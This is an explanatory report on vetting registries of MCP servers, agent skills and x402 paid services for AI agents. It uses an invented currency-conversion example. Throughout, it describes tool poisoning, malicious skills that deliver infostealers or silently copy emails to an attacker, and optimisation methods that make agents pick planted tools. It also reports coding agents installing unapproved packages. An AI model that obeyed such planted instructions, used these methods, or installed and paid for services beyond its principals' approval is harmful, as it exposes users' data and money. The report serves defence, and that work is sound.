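# Vetting third-party API registries for AI agents

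## How AI agents find and call third-party services

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, often without a person approving each call. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can request, such as a database query, a payment or a currency conversion. Some tools belong to the organisation that runs the agent, but many belong to third parties. The agent finds third-party tools through a registry, which is a searchable catalogue of services with details of how to call them. Each entry, or listing, gives a name, a description, a publisher, and either an address to call or a package to install.

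Programmers have used similar registries for years, including npm and PyPI, the main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. A programmer searches, compares packages, perhaps asks a colleague, and installs one. An agent can search for, compare and choose a service in the middle of a task, then send it data or money. Vetting means deciding which services a registry should list and which of those a given agent may use.

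### One call, from search to reply

In an invented example, a furniture importer in Lyon asks its accounting agent to convert forty supplier invoices into euros at the rate for each invoice's date. The invoices are in yen, zloty and dollars and total about €180,000. The agent has no source of exchange rates, so it searches the company's registry and finds five listings, also invented.

| Listing | Publisher shown | What the agent would do to use it |
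|---|---|---|
| Kestrel Rates | A company, under its own web domain | Call a remote server, with an API key (a secret code that identifies the customer) |
| fx-lite | A personal account on GitHub, the code-hosting site | Install an npm package and run it on the importer's machine |
| Halvorsen Bank FX | Another personal GitHub account | Call a remote server, no key needed |
| PennyRate | A payment address | Pay $0.001 per lookup, no account needed |
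| invoice-fx | A third GitHub account | Load a folder of written instructions and a script |

A registry's search method affects which services an agent finds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a registry that matches search queries against names only, according to its documentation, *MCP Subregistry Server*. A currency service named Kestrel Rates would therefore appear there in a search for "rates" but not in one for "currency".

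The first three services work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. An MCP server is the program that offers tools. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol architecture guide). Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server.

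The *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification defines the messages that clients and servers exchange to find and call tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description, a schema for its parameters, and sometimes an output schema and annotations about its behaviour. The host combines these tools with those from every other connected server and gives the model the combined list. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, then the client sends a `tools/call` request. The host passes the result back to the model, which continues the task.

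When a model chooses a tool, most of the information it has about the tool comes from its publisher. Publishers can tailor the wording of their listings, or post many of them, to get their tools chosen. This practice is called selection manipulation.

A tool's parameters also matter because they determine what data the agent sends to the provider. Suppose Kestrel's tool takes two currency codes and a date, while Halvorsen's also requires the full text of the invoice. An agent that picks Halvorsen's tool will send supplier names, prices and bank details to an unknown provider just to get an exchange rate. The protocol allows tools to require more data than they need, but the specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, to catch this kind of leak.

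When the reply arrives, the agent has little to check it against. If the server has declared an output schema, the client should confirm that the result fits it, but a false exchange rate would still fit because it is a number in the right place. An error of two per cent across the batch would misstate the importer's accounts by €3,600, and every message in the exchange would look normal.

### What a listing contains

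Publishers describe an MCP server to the official MCP Registry in a small structured file, `server.json`. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* gives an example for a package. Its `name` field combines the publisher's namespace with a name for the server, as in `io.github.my-username/weather`. This namespace ties the listing to a GitHub account. A company can instead use its own domain with its parts reversed, so Kestrel's listing might be `com.example/kestrel-rates`. The file also includes a one-line `description`, a link to the source code under `repository`, and a `version`.

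A host uses the remaining fields to reach the server. For fx-lite, a `packages` entry would give the store that holds the code (npm), the package's identifier and version, and the settings the program needs at start-up, with any secrets marked. For Kestrel, a `remotes` entry would give a web address and the headers each request needs, including the API key. Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* shows that one listing can hold both kinds of entry, in which case the host chooses between them.

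None of these documented examples includes descriptions of individual tools, which the server supplies after the host connects. A reviewer who has read only the listing therefore has not read the text the model will act on.

A service can change while its registry listing stays the same. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can edit a version's metadata after publication; a publisher who wants a change must submit a new version. But that rule covers only the metadata, and the protocol lets a server's tools change over time. Kestrel could therefore replace its tools tomorrow at the same address, under the same version number.

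### Packages, remote services and skills

The five candidates come in different forms, and the form decides what a reviewer can examine.

A local package such as fx-lite runs on the importer's own machine, with whatever access the host or operating system gives it. That makes it dangerous, but anyone can download the package and read the code that will run. The package is seldom the whole service, though. fx-lite has to get its rates from somewhere, so a reviewer who approves the package also approves that source, perhaps without noticing.

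With a remote service, the code stays on the publisher's computers, so the importer can see the requests and replies but not how the service processes them. The service cannot read the importer's files directly. It receives only what the agent sends, which limits the possible harm, although an agent may send a large amount of data.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a folder containing at least a `SKILL.md` file. At start-up, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a task seems to match, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens scripts and reference files only as it needs them. A reviewer who reads only the description therefore learns what triggers the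 skill but not what it tells the agent to do.

A skill supplies instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so a reviewer cannot reject text just because it tells the agent what to do. The reviewer has to judge whether the instructions suit the skill's stated purpose. The format also has an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, in which the skill's author lists tools as pre-approved to run. Support for it varies between agents. Where a host honours the field without further checks, invoice-fx's author can influence the importer's permissions.

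### Upstream and downstream registries

The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs a directory of MCP servers. The registry stores only metadata, and the code packages are hosted on npm, PyPI, Docker Hub and similar services. The software vendor StackOne (2026) counted just over 23,700 servers through the registry's public interface on 20 August 2026.

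The maintainers of the official Model Context Protocol registry do not endorse the servers it lists. In their launch post, they described its contents as "self-reported information" that others would refine. Downstream registries, such as marketplaces and private company registries, copy its records at intervals, perhaps hourly, and then add or remove listings. The registry's documentation calls the official data "deliberately unopinionated" and leaves curation and ratings to the downstream operators. Host applications are supposed to read from a downstream registry rather than the official one. According to Anthropic's documentation, a downstream registry can, for example, limit its listings to servers that an enterprise has approved, include internal servers that never appear in public, or add usage figures or security audit results.

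The official registry checks that a publisher controls the account or domain in a listing's name, and its maintainers can remove spam and malicious entries. It leaves security scanning to the package stores and downstream operators. fx-lite could therefore be scanned at both npm and the marketplace. Kestrel Rates and Halvorsen Bank FX have no package for npm to scan, so if the marketplace doesn't test them, it is quite possible that nobody has.

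The official registry is also unfinished. On 26 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol page on remote servers still carried a notice that the registry was "currently in preview", with a warning of breaking changes and possible data resets. Anyone building a downstream registry on it should keep a separate record of which listings they approved and why.

MCP's central catalogue is one of several registry designs. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five, including a managed company directory from Microsoft and a scheme in which each agent publishes its own description at a standard web address. Google has since announced Agentic Resource Discovery, an open specification under which organisations publish tools, skills and agents on their own domains and linked registries index them. Google says it wants agents to be able to find what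 they need across organisational boundaries while they are working. Its own registry product covers agents, skills and MCP servers together, much like the mixed list available to the importer's agent.

### Paying without an account

PennyRate comes from a newer kind of catalogue. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Buying access to a commercial API normally requires creating an account, adding a payment method and obtaining an API key, according to Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*. The x402 protocol removes these steps. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which a web server can return in place of the requested data.

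The crypto exchange Coinbase runs a catalogue of such services, the x402 Bazaar, which an agent can use entirely through tool calls. Coinbase's *Discover & pay over MCP* describes the steps. The agent searches the catalogue, which is free and requires no key, and calls PennyRate. PennyRate's server returns an error with the price and payment terms. The agent's payment software signs a payment from a digital wallet and repeats the call with the payment attached. The server verifies and settles the payment, then returns the exchange rate. Forty lookups would cost the importer four cents.

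Getting into the catalogue also takes little effort. Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* describes no separate registration step. The service's own software declares its metadata, and Coinbase's payment processor lists the service after settling a first payment for it. According to Coinbase, searches return at most 20 results, ranked by relevance, recent use and completeness of the metadata.

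The loss of human review is a bigger concern than the four-cent price. Opening an account used to require someone to read the terms, enter a company card and perhaps ask the finance department. An agent with a funded wallet skips those steps. Coinbase's software can restore a pause by stopping at the price and waiting instead of paying automatically, and it also supports spending limits. Base's *Make x402 Payments* describes a wallet connection that requires a person to approve and sign every paid request, and for that reason recommends it mainly for larger purchases.

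### When no person reads the listing

The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It adds that there should always be a human able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that never asks anyone still complies. Some sellers present the absence of a person as a benefit. Coinbase's *Introducing x402 Bazaar* promises that agents can research, use and pay for services "without any human intervention".

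Sample code shows how little can go into choosing a service. The quickstart in x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* fetches a list of services, keeps those that cost less than ten cents, and calls the first one left, without checking who runs it. The code is a teaching example rather than procurement advice, but developers do copy quickstarts.

A bookkeeper who opened the Halvorsen Bank FX listing might wonder why a large bank was publishing from a personal GitHub account, though people also skip the small print, and many programmers install packages they have never examined. A capable model might wonder too, if the host shows it the publisher's name. But MCP tool definitions have no publisher field, so a model that sees only the tool list may have no reason to be suspicious. An agent can also keep using a bad service for every invoice until someone audits the accounts. The check that a person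 would have made at the point of use therefore has to happen earlier, in the registry or in the host's settings.

### Publisher, behaviour and permission

That earlier check has to establish who publishes the service, what it does, and whether this agent may use it here. People tend to use the word "trusted" for all three, and they can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all of them.

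Kestrel's name shows that its publisher controls a domain. Halvorsen's shows that its publisher controls a GitHub account, which doesn't show that the bank has anything to do with the service. Knowing the publisher's identity gives the importer someone to complain to, but it doesn't show whether the rates are right.

Determining what a service does requires evidence of which data it takes, what it returns and what else it does when called. The publisher's identity does not provide that evidence. fx-lite may come from an unknown publisher and still prove, on inspection, to fetch accurate rates and do nothing more, while Kestrel may be exactly the company it appears to be and keep a copy of everything it receives.

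Permission is the question most often left out. A service is unauthorised if it lacks the right to what it offers, as Halvorsen Bank FX would if the bank had never agreed to the use of its name, or as Kestrel would if it resold another firm's data when the licence forbids it. A legitimate service is also unauthorised if the organisation running the agent hasn't approved it. A registry can investigate the first problem on behalf of all its users, but only the importer can settle the second, because the answer depends on the importer's own contracts and rules. For example, PennyRate might have a known owner and flawless rates, but the Lyon office might still have to refuse it because its finance policy requires a proper invoice from every supplier.

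## What malicious and unauthorised services do

A harmful service can exploit five things: the computer it runs on, the model's tendency to follow instructions in text, the data the agent sends, the agent's reliance on the answer, and the agent's power to spend and recommend. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks into twelve categories by the part of an MCP server that carries them, and built working examples of each. The five-part grouping is more useful for vetting because each kind of harm needs a different check. A package on the user's own machine can exploit all five. A remote service can't run code there directly, but it can exploit the other four.

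### Code that runs on installation or launch

Installing a package can be enough to run its publisher's code, because npm lets a package include a script that runs straight after installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a malicious package called `mcp-server-github`. Its name is meant to trick people who want the official package, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. Its script sends out only the machine's name and current folder on every install, but it could have collected passwords too.

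Other malicious code runs only when the service starts. On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers offered to check a trader's volume, points and eligibility for token giveaways. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, a hidden background task began. In Apiiro's test on Windows, it fetched an encrypted payload after about 18 seconds and loaded it into memory. The payload was an infostealer, a program that collects data such as saved passwords and wallet files. A second program watched the clipboard and replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers'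 23 addresses.

Many hosts ask the user to approve each tool call, but that prompt comes too late to stop this attack. The host first reads its settings and starts the server as an ordinary program with the user's permissions. The prompt appears only after the client has connected and the model has picked a tool. Apiiro's malware was already running by then, so refusing every call would not have prevented the infection.

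The prompt also covers only the requests that the host sends to the server, not what the server's own process does with files or the network. Zhao and colleagues add that most hosts restart every registered server each time they open, without asking again, so malicious code runs again too. A more cautious model wouldn't have helped either, because the attack involved no planted instruction and no decision by the model.

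The attackers' addresses received about $49,900 from February onwards, valued at mid-November prices. This figure measures money received, not victims' losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live repositories in the wider operation at the time of Apiiro's report. None of the malware went through npm or PyPI, so their scanners could not have caught it.

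### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

Code can also arrive when someone follows an instruction to download it. OpenClaw is an AI agent with broad access to its user's machine, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), narrated by a researcher's own OpenClaw bot, describes how the malicious skills worked.

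The skills had ordinary names, such as `youtube-summarize-pro`, and tidy documentation. A "Prerequisites" section listed another program that the skill supposedly needed. On Windows, the link led to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. Mac users had to paste in a command whose real destination was encoded. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that sells on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month and steals passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet. The campaign heavily targeted crypto users, with 111 skills for wallets and similar tools. Another 29 skills used variations on ClawHub's name.

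The other six skills used different methods. Three relied on the user running a fake login tool. Two were apparently functional tools for searching the prediction market Polymarket, with a backdoor around line 180 that opened when someone ran a search. A reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed the backdoor. The last, a weather skill, read the bot's secrets file and sent its contents to a web address.

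By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners.

ClawHub responded by adding two automatic checks, VirusTotal and ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then found five harmful skills that the marketplace had failed to block between February and May. Two were advertised as assistants for users of the charting site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign, but with a new server and a different infostealer. A third, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the top of its README file, followed by 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had exposed omnicogg in March, but it could still be downloaded in mid-May. The remaining two contained no malware but took advantage of the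 agent's authority. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

### Tool poisoning

A publisher can cause harm with text alone. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description that are passed to the model but not shown to the user.

The attack works because a model has to act on tool descriptions to use tools. A legitimate description might include an instruction such as "Give dates as year, month, day", and a poisoned description puts a harmful instruction in the same place. That instruction can also affect how the model uses tools on other servers, because the host gives the model the descriptions of every connected tool together. Zhao and colleagues built a tool with a description instructing the model to call it after every other tool and pass it their results for a "security check". If the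 furniture importer's agent connected to a currency server with that description, the server could receive the output of the company's email and banking tools. This could happen even if those tools were not malicious, and every call would follow the protocol.

Skills allow much the same attack, except that the agent is supposed to follow a skill's text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient on group messages, without asking the user or mentioning it. The order to keep quiet suggests that this skill is malicious, since an honest skill might also copy messages to a hidden address, such as a company archive. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, but three lines added to the original 484 told the agent to run a "backup" script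 that uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

OX Security, another vendor, has compared the use of instructions with the use of code. It analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives these shares for the components that OX flagged as suspicious:

| | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs at installation or import |
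|---|---|---|
| Flagged MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Flagged skills | 26% | 0% |

Prompt injection is the general name for planting instructions in text that a model will read. The percentages don't show how common malicious services are, because they cover only what OX flagged. The two kinds of attack account for at most 38% of the flagged MCP servers, so OX flagged most of them for some other reason.

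Skills can still deliver malware despite the 0% figure. A skill normally has no installation program, so an attacker has to get the agent or the user to run something, as the ClawHub campaign did. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own collection, where 84% of the harmful elements were in the skills' instruction files and under 9% were in executable code. But some of those instructions were commands to download and run a script. A reviewer who checks only for harmful instructions or only for ordinary malware can therefore miss an attack that starts with one and ends with the other.

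OX also found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. This suggests that most were malicious from the start, although attackers also hijack legitimate services.

### Data the agent sends voluntarily

Some services collect data by requiring the agent to provide it, so they don't need to break into anything. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests health information, supposedly to avoid allergies. Halvorsen Bank FX, which demands the full text of each invoice, would work the same way.

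Zhao and colleagues class this as a form of metadata poisoning, but it needs a separate check. A search for suspicious commands won't find a parameter called `allergies`, so the reviewer has to ask whether the job needs the data. This takes some judgement, since a restaurant may have a good reason to ask about a nut allergy but none to ask for a medical history.

Skills can also contain an explicit instruction to send data, as 44% of those in OX's figures did. Only 26% contained prompt injection, so OX must count some of these instructions separately. Some may be harmless; a weather skill, for example, has to send a location. But Plan Refine, a skill that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, rerouted the agent's requests to the Claude models through an attacker's server, which then received every prompt, piece of code and business document that the agent handled.

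### False results

A service can also do its job badly on purpose. Zhao and colleagues describe an investment tool that gives accurate analysis until it recommends a particular stock, and a service that returns a genuine system log with a note at the end claiming that someone has already fixed the problems. The second may be harder to catch, since everything before the note is true.

These examples come from researchers rather than crime reports. The cases from Koi, Unit 42 and Apiiro include no clear example of a service that sold false data. This is only weak evidence that false results are uncommon, because few people recalculate an exchange rate, while most would notice an empty wallet. Such services may still be rare, since stealing from a wallet pays better than giving a false exchange rate.

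### Spending and recommending

The last two of Unit 42's five skills used powers that the user had already given the agent. One, money-radar, offered advice on overseas banks, brokers and crypto exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from an outside website. Each product had an affiliate link, which tracks referrals so that the referrer can earn a commission, and the skill's instructions required the agent always to use those links. The publisher could change the advice at any time by editing the list, without touching the skill.

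Affiliate links are legal, and many review sites depend on them for income. They are a problem here because a user would think the recommendation was the agent's own judgement, when someone with a financial interest had chosen the options.

The other skill, letssendit, was a front-running scheme, in which someone buys an asset ahead of purchases they know are coming. Agents that installed it paid cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet on their own. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price, before allocating any to them. The token then went on public sale. Outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell at a profit. Unit 42 calls this fraud but doesn't say how much money was involved.

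Neither skill had to steal a password. The agents were using their wallets and giving advice, as their users had set them up to do, so an antivirus program would have had little to detect.

### The two senses of "unauthorised"

A service may lack the right to the brand it uses, as Halvorsen Bank FX might. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a fake server named `official-paypal-server`, which a model could easily select over the real `paypal-mcp-server`. Liu and colleagues found one publisher with 85 skills, each imitating a different brand. Straiker, a security company, traced a copy of a genuine MCP server for the Oura health ring. The attackers had added malware, left out the original author and submitted the copy to the MCP Market registry, where it appeared beside legitimate servers.

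All the real cases here involved malware as well, but an unauthorised service can be harmless in every other way. If Kestrel resold data in breach of a licence, its rates might still be accurate for years. The customer may find out about the breach only when the original supplier cuts off access. Malware surveys don't count such services, so they can't be used to estimate how common these services are.

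An agent can also use a legitimate service that its organisation never approved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions, collected by the research group Glow Labs, in which coding agents installed or suggested outdated MCP servers. In one, a user asked the agent to set up a GitHub server, and it chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of GitHub's own. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data. The user had asked for a kind of tool, and nobody had chosen the specific server.

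Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a test in which researchers registered some unclaimed package names that appeared in files that agents read. Under those names, they published packages that would contact the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server. Machines at other large companies followed, and the records showed that coding agents had been involved in the installations. It's hard to see how a company could have approved a package that was less than an hour old.

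### Honest services with security flaws

The old GitHub server and the other reference servers in the same archived repository were legitimate software, but Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets an instruction to the model can make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The host allows the call because the developer has already approved web browsing.

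The maintainers archived the repository in May 2025 and replied that they would not release a fix from it. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw, but the outdated packages it counted had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, separates malicious skills from vulnerable ones. Malicious skills are meant to cause harm, while vulnerable ones give somebody else an opening to cause it, for example by handling passwords carelessly or reading text from websites that anyone can edit. The report's examples include a skill from the site Moltbook that has agents fetch new instructions from the site every few hours. The skill may be innocent, but whoever controls the site could redirect the agents of 1.5 million users.

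A registry should remove a malicious service and warn the people who installed it, whereas a flawed service may only need a repair, if someone still maintains it. But an attacker who gets in through a flawed service can do the importer as much damage as a malicious one.

### Why prevalence estimates differ

Counts of malicious skills from early 2026 range from well under 1% to more than 10%.

| Who counted | What they searched | What they counted | Result |
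|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (vendor), early February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi (vendor), 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 (under 8%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor), February | 3,984 skills ever hosted on ClawHub | Skills with a critical-level warning | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor), February | A historical copy of ClawHub | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (about 1.9% of the 3,984) |
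| Liu and colleagues (universities), January | 98,380 skills in two other registries | Malicious behaviour confirmed by test and review | 157 (0.16%) |

Unit 42 cites an even higher figure from Bitdefender, another vendor, of about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues searched for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and agreed that 157 were malicious. Liu and colleagues call this a lower bound, which is reasonable because 93% of the rejected candidates they sampled contained triggers that hadn't gone off within the minute.

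But a stricter test can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the share would be only 4.4%, far below Koi's 11.9%. The researchers also looked in different places. ClawHub was a new marketplace under active attack, while the two registries in the university study indexed skills from public GitHub repositories, where many developers keep ordinary work.

Repeated uploads affect the results even more. Without the 335 skills from the main campaign, Koi's result falls to 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and without that publisher their result falls to 0.07%. The two studies' original results differ by a factor of about 75, but with these uploads removed they differ by a factor of about three. Koi's 11.9% therefore mostly measures how many copies one group uploaded to one marketplace. Bulk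 uploading takes little effort, and the FakeGit campaign described in Island's *AgentBaiting* used more than 800 repositories disguised as skills or MCP servers.

Other headline figures don't count malicious services. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) covers a study by the vendor Noma Security, which looked for risky abilities such as running code or changing data. Many people install servers because they can run code. Snyk's 13.4% likewise counts warnings. Its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so their 76 confirmed cases are also a minimum.

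The vendors sell protection against the threats they count, and Koi's post promotes its own scanner, so their definitions need checking, but this alone is no reason to reject their findings. Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check them. But Unit 42's work is not fully independent support for Koi's, because it lists a Koi product among Palo Alto Networks' own. The university team has no scanner to sell, and the registries eventually removed all 157 skills it reported.

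These percentages do not measure how likely an agent is to use a malicious service. A single bad listing that comes up first in a search may do more harm than a hundred that never appear.

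## How an agent comes to choose a bad service

A malicious service does no harm until an agent picks it. Usually, a search first puts the listing on a shortlist, because a model can't usefully read thousands of tool descriptions at once, and the model then chooses it over the others. Researchers call these stages retrieval and selection, and a publisher can manipulate both. An agent can also skip these stages by naming a package it remembers from training, as the coding agents that installed outdated MCP servers did.

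To be chosen, a service must make the shortlist and then be picked from it, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Lyon importer's agent runs a new search for each of forty invoices, wording the request slightly differently each time. Halvorsen Bank FX makes the shortlist in 60% of the searches, and the model picks it from 15% of those shortlists, so it gets 9% of the work, or about four invoices. Its publisher then rewrites the description without changing the service. Halvorsen now makes the shortlist in 90% of the searches and is picked from 55% of those shortlists, so it gets about twenty invoices.

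### Filling the shortlist

Many tool searches match by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search compares the user's request with every listing and returns the closest matches, often five or ten. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) showed that an attacker can take every place in those results.

The attacker can publish many listings but can't see the registry's search software or the honest listings. It starts with typical requests for one kind of task and uses a language model to write thousands of candidate tool descriptions, each meant to suit a batch of those requests. It then keeps a small set, chosen so that every request has at least five planted descriptions close to it. It measures closeness with its own embedding model, which works well enough even when the registry uses a different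 one.

Jawad and Brunel tried this on ToolBench, a research catalogue of 11,759 tools. For each of ten tasks, they used 100 requests to build the attack and 50 others to test it. On average the attacker needed 145 planted listings, about 1.2% of the catalogue. For 91% of the test requests, planted tools then filled all five places on the shortlist, and agents called one about 95% of the time. With only 30 planted listings, agents still chose a planted tool around 90% of the time. When the attacker instead planted 200 listings that targeted no particular request, agents chose one at most 1% of the time.

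A better model helps little against this attack because the honest tools never reach the model, so the most it can do is decline to use any tool. The three models in the main test, all from OpenAI, gave nearly identical results.

The test requests, however, concerned the same ten tasks that the attacker had prepared for. An attacker targeting currency conversion requests can easily guess how people will phrase them, but capturing every kind of request in a large registry would take far more listings. The method also depends on how the registry searches. An attacker would have to adapt it for Anthropic's registry, which matches only names, but anyone can put the word "rates" in a name.

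### Winning the comparison

Once a listing is on the shortlist, its publisher wants the model to prefer it. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem, which in words is:

*Find the description d that maximises the average, over many wordings q of the same request, of the probability that the agent calls d when it sees q and the rival tools, while the difference between d and an honest description stays below a small limit.*

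The average matters because users phrase the same request in many ways, and a description that works for only one phrasing is of little use to an attacker. The limit keeps the text natural enough to get past a reviewer. The attacker usually sees only which tool the agent picked, not how close the decision was, and so searches for a good description by trial and error.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a tool name and description that agents will choose. One model proposes a name and description, an agent works through a set of requests, and the first model revises its proposal after seeing how often the agent chose the tool. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The attacker is an ordinary tool provider who can see rivals' listings and its own usage figures.

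The experiment used ten tasks from ToolBench, such as weather forecasts and address lookups, each with five real APIs and 100 requests. Before any changes, the models chose each tool for about 20% of requests on average, as expected with five similar tools. The attack raised this share to 81.6% on DeepSeek's model, the source of the paper's headline figure. The average across the six models was about 56%, and Llama 3.1 reached only 34%. These are the best results from the ten rounds, so they slightly overstate the attack's effect.

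The researchers also tried a much simpler method, adding the same few sentences of praise to every description, including claims of popularity and an endorsement. This beat the optimised text on five of the six models. The models could not check any of these claims. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) models a similar attack, in which a copy of an honest description also claims official verification or company approval.

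Boastful descriptions are easy to spot, though. In October, *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) described an attack meant to make the text inconspicuous as well as effective. The attacker practises on a stand-in agent, which chooses between an honest tool, an imitation of it and several unrelated tools. After each attempt, a second model rewrites the imitation's description, using a record of which earlier versions were chosen and a score for how natural each one reads. This takes about four and a half minutes per tool.

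They tested the results on three collections of tools:

- MetaTool, with 199 tools drawn mainly from OpenAI plugins
- MCP-Atlas, with 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers
- TSABench, their own set of 144 tools from real MCP servers

The agents ran on Llama 3.3, three Qwen models and GPT-5. On average, they picked the imitation 83.23% of the time. GPT-5 did so in 92.13% of the TSABench tests, although the attacker had never practised on that model.

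An agent that can't tell two tools apart should pick the imitation about half the time, so those figures should be compared with a baseline near 50%, not zero. In the same study, a crude attack copied the legitimate tool's description and marked it as important. On models the attacker hadn't used to develop the attack, agents chose that imitation 47.6% of the time. They chose the one with optimised text 81.9% of the time, so optimisation added about 34 percentage points. With three legitimate tools able to do the job, agents still chose the imitation 75.88% of the time. When the attacker planted three imitations instead of one, agents chose one of them 95.03% of the time.

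Dai and colleagues then ran the descriptions through five detectors. None flagged more than 4.25% of them on TSABench or 6.36% on MetaTool. The detectors mostly look for hidden instructions or suspicious intent, but these descriptions contain little except plausible advertising.

People did no better. Twenty participants recruited online ranked sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest descriptions had an average rank of 4.03 and the optimised ones 4.00, while those from the two crudest attacks averaged 2.57 and 2.68. The study was small, and its participants don't review tools for a living, so a specialist might notice more. But some hosts, such as the coding agent Cline, ask for approval by showing the user a tool's description before calling it, and a typical user would probably see nothing wrong with the optimised descriptions.

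A malicious tool can also pose as a helper for the honest one instead of competing with it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, built tools that offered to prepare or check the input for a popular tool, so that agents called them just before it. This worked against at least 75% of the 66 real tools they tested, which came from two widely used kits for building agents. In the importer's case, a tool that offered to put dates into Kestrel's preferred format could receive each request before Kestrel did, so the agent could choose the right rate service and still send data to an attacker.

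### Planted listings in a paid catalogue

The studies above mostly test one stage at a time. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested both stages together, using a public catalogue of services that take payment through x402, as PennyRate does. The search compared each request with the names, descriptions and tags in the catalogue and returned ten listings, from which a model chose one.

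The tests covered 12 categories, such as weather and document generation, with 15 requests in each. The models were MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 2,160 decisions, 540 used a catalogue containing one planted listing with carefully crafted wording. The other 1,620 used a catalogue containing one, three or five planted listings that simply looked realistic, each under a different web domain.

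| What the attacker planted in each category | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| One listing with crafted wording | 68.8% to 71.8%, depending on the model |
| One realistic listing | 27.5% |
| Three realistic listings | About 49% |
| Five realistic listings | 60.2% |

One well-written listing therefore did better than five ordinary ones. The three models also behaved similarly, which suggests the problem comes more from choosing services by their publishers' text than from any particular model.

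Competition made a large difference. Five planted listings won 93.3% of the choices in document generation but only 13% to 20% in the crowded crypto category. A registry with many listings may still have little competition. In an April 2026 snapshot of a live x402 registry, the researchers found 13,760 services under just 420 domains, with 77.5% of the services under a single domain.

The experiment used a search engine that the researchers built, which used a trust score only to break ties. Coinbase's catalogue also ranks services by recent use, so a newly planted listing might do worse there. Li and colleagues therefore say their results show a consistent effect in this set-up, not that every registry or agent would behave the same way.

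### Sellers who exaggerate

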